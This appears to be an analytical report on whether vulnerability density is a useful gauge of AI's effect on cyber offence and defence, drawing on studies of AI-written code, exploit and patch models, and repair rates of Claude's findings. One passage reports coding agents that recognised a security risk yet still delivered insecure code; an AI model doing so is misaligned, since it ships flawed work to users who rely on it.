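*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined "silent" pull requests by AI agents, which are proposed changes that nobody discussed, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in a project's number of vulnerabilities. Human changes might score just as well, because most changes to a program have little to do with security. A change that fixes one vulnerability and adds another also counts as no net change. Even if only 1% of changes each added one vulnerability, a project that merged 300 changes in three weeks, as curl did, would gain three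 in that time.

Even changes meant to improve security can introduce flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related changes among more than 33,000 made by AI agents. A few weaknesses recurred in them, such as path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces published vulnerabilities back to code written by AI. It scanned 46,831 security advisories published between May 2025 and 24 March 2026 and linked 78 CVEs to such code, 43 of them of High or Critical severity. The monthly number of such CVEs rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

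The 78 CVEs are only 0.17% of the advisories, but AI may also have written some of the flawed code behind the rest. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, which researchers generally need to trace a flaw to the change that caused it. AI code is also hard to recognise once someone has removed the labels that coding tools leave. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, on OpenClaw, an AI agent program apparently built largely by vibe coding. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20. Zhao therefore treats the 78 CVEs as a lower bound and not as a ratio.

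The monthly increase doesn't measure quality any better, because programmers were using AI for more of their code and the world's CVE total was rising too. To calculate defect density, the researchers would also need to know how many lines AI had written.

### Instant software

Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects that people will increasingly have an AI write a program for one purpose, and perhaps delete it afterwards, instead of buying one. He argues that this "instant software" is vulnerable in a different way from products that millions of people use. An attacker usually has no copy to study, and a flaw in a program made for one office does not expose other offices. If the program is deleted after an afternoon, attackers have only that afternoon to exploit its flaws.

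He also thinks this protection is limited, because much instant software will stay on networks for a long time and some will end up in shared libraries, where attackers can download and analyse it.

Instant software would make reported density less informative. A flaw in a program that only one office uses will rarely get a CVE, just as a flaw in a company's own website rarely does. If such programs doubled the amount of code in the world and none of their flaws got a CVE, reported density across all code would halve. Leaving these programs out of the count would keep the figure unchanged, but it would then cover a shrinking share of the world's software.

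The number of uncatalogued flaws could be very large. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's report that its users were creating more than 100,000 applications a day in early 2026. If one in a hundred resembled the 200 audited applications, they would add almost 6,000 vulnerabilities a day, over ten times the number of CVEs published daily in October 2026. However, a single CVE from 2025 covers overly weak database access rules in many separate websites generated by Lovable.

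That entry also casts doubt on Schneier's argument that instant software helps defenders because the code is so diverse. *AI Code in the Wild* found nearly identical insecure patterns in unrelated projects and attributes them to the projects' use of the same models. An attacker who knows a mistake that a model often makes could test thousands of custom-made websites for it without seeing their code. For example, the attacker might find an access-control flaw by changing the customer number in a web address.

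### Could AI write safer code than people?

Schneier wrote in April 2026 that instant software was generally full of vulnerabilities, but that AI might eventually write code with essentially none. One reason is that AI systems that find vulnerabilities can help train other models to avoid them. A model could get feedback on millions of attempts, while a programmer may never hear about a flaw that someone finds years later.

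The rise in secure solutions from Sonnet 4 to Fable 5.1 supports this view, as does Fable 5.1's result on a task from Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. The original programmers had made its error log available to anyone on the network. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 read the code that serves files, found that this code skipped the login check, and made the log accessible only after login. No other combination of model and agent software had solved this task securely.

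Many of the remaining mistakes also look preventable. Deng and colleagues attribute 55% of their vulnerabilities to general rules that the user had not mentioned, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. A model can learn such rules once and apply them everywhere. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning. Agent software could block completion until the agent has dealt with the risk.

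Deng and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve the problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the weaker Terra. But those two models belong to the same generation, and in Endor Labs' tests GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, did much better than Sol.

A more lasting obstacle is that security can depend on facts missing from the code, as in Saxe's example of the patient records. Cable (2026), in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, says that his customers' problems increasingly come from missing context. His company, Corridor, sells security guardrails for AI coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the point is sound, since a human contractor who did not know a company's rules could make the same mistakes.

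Of Fable 5.1's working solutions, 57% still failed the security tests. This does not show whether the model already writes safer code than a typical programmer, because the tasks were drawn from past human mistakes. A fair test would give programmers and AI agents the same features to write, chosen without regard to past mistakes, and have the same auditors count the vulnerabilities in each finished program.

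## From vulnerability density to a forecast of attack and defence

Even if researchers ran that fair test and measured the vulnerability density of AI-written code exactly, they would not know how many attacks to expect. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, turn it into a working attack and use it before defenders repair it, and AI affects each of these steps.

### From lines of code to known attacks

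In *Curves of Error*, Geer wrote the steps as a product of five quantities:

exploits that become known each year = S × F × V × E × P

An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Geer's value |
|---|---|---|
| S | New lines of code a year | 100 billion |
| F | Flaws per line | 0.04 |
| V | Share of flaws that are vulnerabilities | 1% |
| E | Share of vulnerabilities that attackers turn into exploits | 0.5% |
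| P | Share of those exploits that become known | 50% |

The product is 100,000 exploits a year. Defect density is F, and vulnerability density is F × V, which is 0.4 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code with these values.

Geer offered this as a rough estimate, and other figures in the same article would change it greatly. Veracode's figure of 0.1 vulnerabilities per KLOC would reduce the total to 25,000. In one commercial database, 5.8% of very serious vulnerabilities had an exploit or a demonstration of one, and using that share for E would raise the total to almost 1.2 million. Geer set P at 50% because he had no evidence either way.

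He also cites Dave Aitel's argument that there is a shortage of people who can turn vulnerabilities into exploits, not of vulnerabilities. AI is changing that shortage. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. E can therefore rise sharply while the code's vulnerability density stays the same.

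Geer's product leaves out what defenders do. A forecast of attack and defence must also account for the share of vulnerabilities that defenders find and fix first, how long users take to install the fixes, and attacks that need no software flaw.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country depends on 100 million lines of code with 0.05 vulnerabilities per KLOC. Some years later, it depends on three times as much code. Vulnerability density has halved, but attackers have much better tools.

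| | Today | Later, no fixes | Later, defenders fix 95% first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (millions) | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Vulnerabilities per KLOC | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Vulnerabilities present | 5,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Share attackers can find | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Share defenders fix first | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Vulnerabilities attackers can use | 50 | 1,500 | 75 |

Without defenders, the number of usable vulnerabilities rises thirtyfold even though vulnerability density has halved. To keep the number at 50 through lower density alone, density would have to fall to one-sixtieth of its starting level.

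The estimate multiplies its inputs, so halving any one of them halves the result, and the inputs that can change most matter most. Density changes by a factor of two and code size by a factor of three, while the share of vulnerabilities that attackers can find and the share that defenders leave unfixed each change by a factor of 20. The result is especially sensitive to the share left unfixed. If defenders fix 90% instead of 95%, the number of vulnerabilities attackers can use doubles to 150, which cancels the benefit of halving the density. If they fix 99%, the number falls to 15.

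The figure of 75 depends on attackers and defenders finding vulnerabilities independently. If both find the easy ones first, attackers may have none left to use. If attackers are good at finding the ones defenders miss, they could use all 375 that remain.

It also assumes that users install every fix immediately. On a computer with none of the fixes, attackers can still use all 1,500 vulnerabilities, and probably others that the fixes have revealed. If one computer in five has none of the fixes, the average computer has 75 + 0.2 × 1,425 = 360 usable vulnerabilities. Leaving a fifth of computers without updates therefore raises the average almost as much as a fivefold rise in density would.

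### When bugs become easier for everyone to find

Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under ideal conditions, publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. His result also applies to anything else that makes bugs easier or harder to find.

Suppose that people test a program at random and fix each bug as soon as it appears. They find the easiest bugs first, so further progress is slow. After t tests, the chance that the next test causes a security failure is about:

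K ÷ t

K depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that every bug is λ times harder to find. Each test by an attacker is only 1/λ as likely to succeed, but the defenders' t tests were also worth only t/λ of the easier kind. The attacker's chance is therefore:

(1/λ) × K ÷ (t/λ) = K ÷ t

The two effects cancel, even if bugs become easier to find. Density enters the model through K, so code with half as many bugs of every kind is twice as safe. Doubling the amount of testing also makes code twice as safe.

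The result depends on there being many independent bugs, which are discovered at random and repaired immediately. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson explains that the result is meant to draw attention to whatever breaks the symmetry in practice. He warns that K ÷ t holds only once the system has settled down, and that temporary effects may matter most.

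AI produces such a temporary effect because defenders did their past testing with weaker tools. Suppose a new tool makes each test 20 times as effective, and defenders run s tests with it after t tests with the old one. An attacker with the same tool then has this chance of success per test:

20K ÷ (t + 20s)

When the tool appears, s is zero and the attacker's chance is 20 times its old level. It is still 10 times that level when the defenders have run a twentieth as many tests with the new tool as they ran with the old one, and it returns to the old level only when they have run nearly as many.

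Slow repairs leave software vulnerable for longer. Anderson cites a study from the 1980s which found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. New code also keeps adding bugs, so the number of bugs in a program may level off when new bugs offset the repairs.

Anderson's earlier paper describes a more lasting advantage for attackers. If a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who needs only one can find it in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who spend a million hours find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that they have found the attacker's bug is only 0.1%. Cutting the density of bugs to a tenth would increase the attacker's search to 10,000 hours, but the defenders' chance of having found the same bug would still be 0.1%.

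### When both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask how this balance changes when both sides spend more. If a system has N vulnerabilities, attackers find A of them and defenders find D, the expected number that only the attackers know is:

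A × (N − D) ÷ N

The worked example uses the same formula, with N = 7,500, A = 1,500 and D = 7,125. If both sides always find equal numbers in a system with 1,000 vulnerabilities, the formula gives these results:

| Found by each side | Known only to attackers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

When both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides rarely find the same vulnerabilities. Once each side finds more than half of the vulnerabilities, further investment helps defenders, because they leave fewer and fewer undiscovered. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that better automated tools could move both sides from the first stage towards the second.

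The formula assumes that attackers and defenders discover vulnerabilities independently, that discoveries rise in proportion to effort, and that nobody adds new vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the general pattern still holds if discoveries overlap or each one takes more effort than the last. Automated tools may increase the overlap, which would help the defenders. The duplicate reports that OpenSSL received in 2026 suggest that the overlap can be large.

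The assumption about new vulnerabilities is harder to drop. Defenders reach the favourable end of the table only if they find vulnerabilities faster than developers add them.

In this model, halving the density may achieve little. If each side finds 100 vulnerabilities whether N is 1,000 or 500, halving N only reduces the number known solely to attackers from 90 to 80. In the worked example, halving the density halves the danger, because attackers find a fixed share of the vulnerabilities that exist rather than a fixed number. Anyone forecasting from density has to decide which assumption is closer to the truth, and that can't be determined from any of the historical density series.

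### Discovery, repair and installation

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, focus on how quickly a search runs out of things to find. They cite evidence that the rate of discovery follows a power law:

rate = c × t^(−k)

Here c is the initial rate, which is higher for software with more vulnerabilities. The exponent k sets how fast the rate falls. The model uses k = 3 for basic fuzzing and about 0.4 for groups of people working separately.

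If the search starts at t = 1, a fuzzer can never find more than c/2 vulnerabilities, and it finds 99% of those by t = 10. The group of people finds about 5c by t = 10 and 25c by t = 100, and its total keeps rising without limit. The total is bounded only when k is greater than 1. Musa's curve for OpenBSD behaves like k = 1 in the long run, so its total is also unbounded.

Lohn and Jackson conclude that a tool that only speeds up the search for vulnerabilities helps defenders, because they can find everything it can detect before they release the software. A tool that keeps finding new vulnerabilities may do more harm than good, because the discoveries continue long after release. They therefore recommend developing tools for speed rather than creativity.

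The AI searches of 2026 look more like the creative kind, because they found flaws in OpenBSD and OpenSSL that people and fuzzers had missed for decades. But a slow decline over a few years need not continue forever in a program of fixed length. The flood that Lohn and Jackson fear could come first, followed by the exhaustion that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

Lohn and Jackson also model the race between patches and exploits. About 80% of vulnerabilities have a patch by the day of disclosure, while attackers take about 50 days to produce exploits for half of them. Installation is much slower, and for half of all vulnerabilities, only about half of machines have the patch after 100 days.

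Writing patches instantly would therefore reduce the peak share of exposed computers by only about 13%. Installing them five times faster would reduce the peak by about 25%, and the benefit would grow with time. (Lohn and Jackson say exposure after 100 days would fall by "400 percent", which is impossible. They probably mean it would fall to a fifth.) An equal improvement on both sides would favour attackers. If AI wrote both patches and exploits instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than in 2022, because users would still install patches slowly.

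### How many of Claude's findings have been fixed?

Anthropic's searches with Claude since late 2025 provide the best public record of how far repair can fall behind discovery. The table uses figures from Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck and a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
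| 7 April | All potential vulnerabilities found | – | Under 1% |
| 22 May | 530 reported bugs of high or critical severity | 75 | 14% |
| About September | All findings, roughly 26,000 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | All 37,966 candidates | 629 | 1.7% |
| 2 November | 5,087 reported bugs of any severity | 629 | 12% |

The 1.7% is weak evidence of how fast maintainers work, because nobody had told them about most of the candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic says this human review limits how many it can report.

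The 12% is a fairer measure of repair, but it is right-censored, because about half of the reports seem to have come after VulnCheck's count and maintainers had only a couple of months to fix them. If all 629 fixes were for the older reports, about a quarter of those reports would have been fixed. The true number of fixes may also be higher, since Anthropic can miss unannounced repairs.

Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic would not release details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). The dashboard now gives details of some findings. For each of the others, it publishes a code computed from the details so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not altered them. Once Anthropic has reported a finding, the dashboard also shows any severity ratings from Claude, the security firm or the maintainer, but outsiders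 cannot check those ratings until the details appear.

Volunteers maintain much of this software. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. A company like Mozilla may be able to fix 95% first, as in the worked example, but volunteer projects have fallen far short of that.

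A fix also protects only the people who install it. Geer foresaw in 2019 that AI might find bugs faster than the market could fix them. He suggested that governments might then make automatic updates compulsory, much as some require vaccinations for schoolchildren.

### Attacks that need no software flaw

Even software with no vulnerabilities would leave many ways in. Lohn and Jackson model phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick employees into giving access. Each extra email increases the chance that someone falls for it, but also the chance that someone reports it. If c is the chance that a recipient clicks and a the chance that an email raises an alarm, the chance that n emails succeed without detection is:

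(1 − (1 − c)^n) × (1 − a)^n

With ordinary emails, which 3% of recipients click, the attacker does best by sending 26 and succeeds 28% of the time. If AI raises the click rate to 30%, an attacker who sends nine emails succeeds 84% of the time. The 84% figure is correct only if employees report 0.5% of the emails. At the 1.5% reporting rate that Lohn and Jackson list, it would be about 77%. If automatic detection also improves from 1% to 25%, the attacker's chance falls back to 28%. Vulnerability density has no effect on any of these results.

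According to AlgeriaTech, exploits were the starting point for 32% of intrusions in the latest annual data from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, and for 20% of breaches in Verizon's data. Eliminating every vulnerability would therefore not have directly prevented most of these attacks. SecurityWeek reports that email phishing accounted for only 6% of intrusions in Mandiant's data, down from 22% in 2022. Attackers might return to phishing if exploits became harder to find.

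### Recent forecasts

Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no single answer to whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more. Lohn expects AI to make systems more secure overall if defenders can keep up with the discovery of new vulnerabilities, but he also expects it to add code and complexity. Defenders need reliable AI because a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack, whereas attackers can usually tolerate mistakes. He therefore recommends rewarding reliability and funding both provable security and patches that don't require a restart.

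His longer review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Both advantages would remain at any vulnerability density. Lohn also lists 44 likely effects of AI, but he calls the assessments preliminary, and the list gives no way to add them up.

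*Tipping the Scales* (2025), written by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, is more pessimistic. It finds that AI has so far helped defenders by letting them respond at scale, but that more autonomous models could favour attackers. One of its concerns is the growing cost of running the most capable models. Smaller defenders who can afford one search like that of OpenBSD may still be unable to pay for repeated searches of all the software they use.

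Many organisations do not install the patches they already have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Firms without these protections have relied partly on attackers not bothering with them. If an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labour and brings in $5,000 on average, a criminal has no reason to try it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same firm becomes a profitable target even though its software has not changed.

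This seriously limits Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. More investment on both sides may eventually favour defence, but these firms may not invest until an attack has already hurt them. Consistent with this, an analysis in Lawfare argues that automation makes the least difference when states attack large, wealthy organisations, because those defenders have more data and AI works better with it.

Schneier expects danger in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he argues that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it, and that many systems never receive patches. In the long term, he expects AI to search all software for flaws as a normal part of development and to write more secure code. Carlini and colleagues make a similar forecast by analogy with fuzzers, which helped attackers at first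 but became a standard tool of defence. The analogy is only partly reassuring, since Lohn and Jackson's model suggests that fuzzers helped defenders because they quickly stop finding new flaws.

Only Buterin's forecast, of those described here, relies on a past fall in defect density. The formal models include the number or quality of bugs, but not whether it is rising or falling. Lohn and CNAS base their forecasts on what AI can do and how people will use it, while Murphy and Stone base theirs on attackers' costs and firms' habits. Schneier expects cleaner code to result from better AI, and his *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists the abundance of vulnerabilities as an unknown. His forecast could still be right if density had never fallen, but it would be doubtful if repairs stayed as slow as they were for the vulnerabilities Claude found in 2026.

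### Other indicators

The cost of finding each vulnerability reflects the effort of discovery, which density leaves out. The OpenBSD search produced several dozen findings for under $20,000. If "several dozen" means 30 to 60, each finding cost at most about $330 to $670, though many were probably minor. A rising cost for the same tool on the same program would suggest that the tool was running out of flaws it could find. Shostack + Friends Blog calls for a standard measure of vulnerabilities found per watt, because a company can also find more vulnerabilities just by spending more on computing. That measure would still exclude the cost of building an exploit or a patch.

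The price of an exploit reflects more of the attacker's difficulties than vulnerability density does. Sandboxing and similar defences can force an attacker to combine several vulnerabilities, which raises the cost of an attack even if the density stays the same. The broker Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone, according to 9to5Mac, compared with up to $3 million on an earlier list that SecurityWeek cites. ForkLog reports that faster updates have shortened the time an exploit works.

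These prices are advertised offers, not sales, and a rival, Operation Zero, had advertised $20 million while the older Crowdfense list was still current. Prices can also rise because governments have more money to spend. The offers cover the best-defended phones, so they are a poor guide to the security of Murphy and Stone's firms. A sharp fall in prices could still be a useful warning, because it would suggest that AI had made exploits easier to produce.

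Another measure compares the date of the first attack with the date of the patch. On average, the first attack came 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the average is now seven days before the patch and concludes that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists. The average alone does not prove this. If attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 200 days before it, the average is 11 days before the patch, even though nine of the ten attacks came after it. Still, unlike vulnerability density, this measure reflects how quickly attackers act relative to defenders.

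Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, sees the shorter times as good news. It argued in 2026 that attackers prefer cheap old flaws, and that better patching has forced them to rely on new ones. Another explanation is that exploits have become easier to write. Exploit prices could help to decide between these explanations, since prices should rise if better patching is the cause and fall if exploits are easier to write.

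Aspen Digital builds on a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that sorts measures into threat, vulnerability and consequence (Security Boulevard's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025)). Vulnerability density belongs to the second group and does not measure the number of attackers or the damage they do. The framework relies on trends more than on exact levels. Trends are reliable only if measurement errors stay roughly constant, and Geer had already concluded that errors in the CVE count do not.

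Several of Aspen Digital's measures have improved. More than half of the applications that Veracode scans now have no major flaw, compared with under a quarter in 2010. This measure separates serious flaws from harmless ones, but it depends on the size of the applications. The average estimated chance that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability fell by almost a third in less than five years. This average reflects attackers' interest, but it also falls when organisations such as the Linux kernel's developers publish thousands of low-risk vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital's evidence that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was flat or falling does not fit the increases that Google and VulnCheck reported for 2026.

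The repair figures Aspen Digital cites are the most useful addition to density. The testing company Cobalt found that its customers took 112 days to fix the most serious flaws in 2017 and 37 days in 2024. Across Veracode's customers, half of all flaws were still open after 243 days. If the number of open flaws keeps halving every 243 days, about 35% remain after a year. The share of applications with flaws left unfixed for more than a year rose from 42% to 49%, which Aspen Digital blames largely on companies assigning engineers to new features. This backlog can grow even as new code gets cleaner, if developers fix flaws more slowly than people find them.
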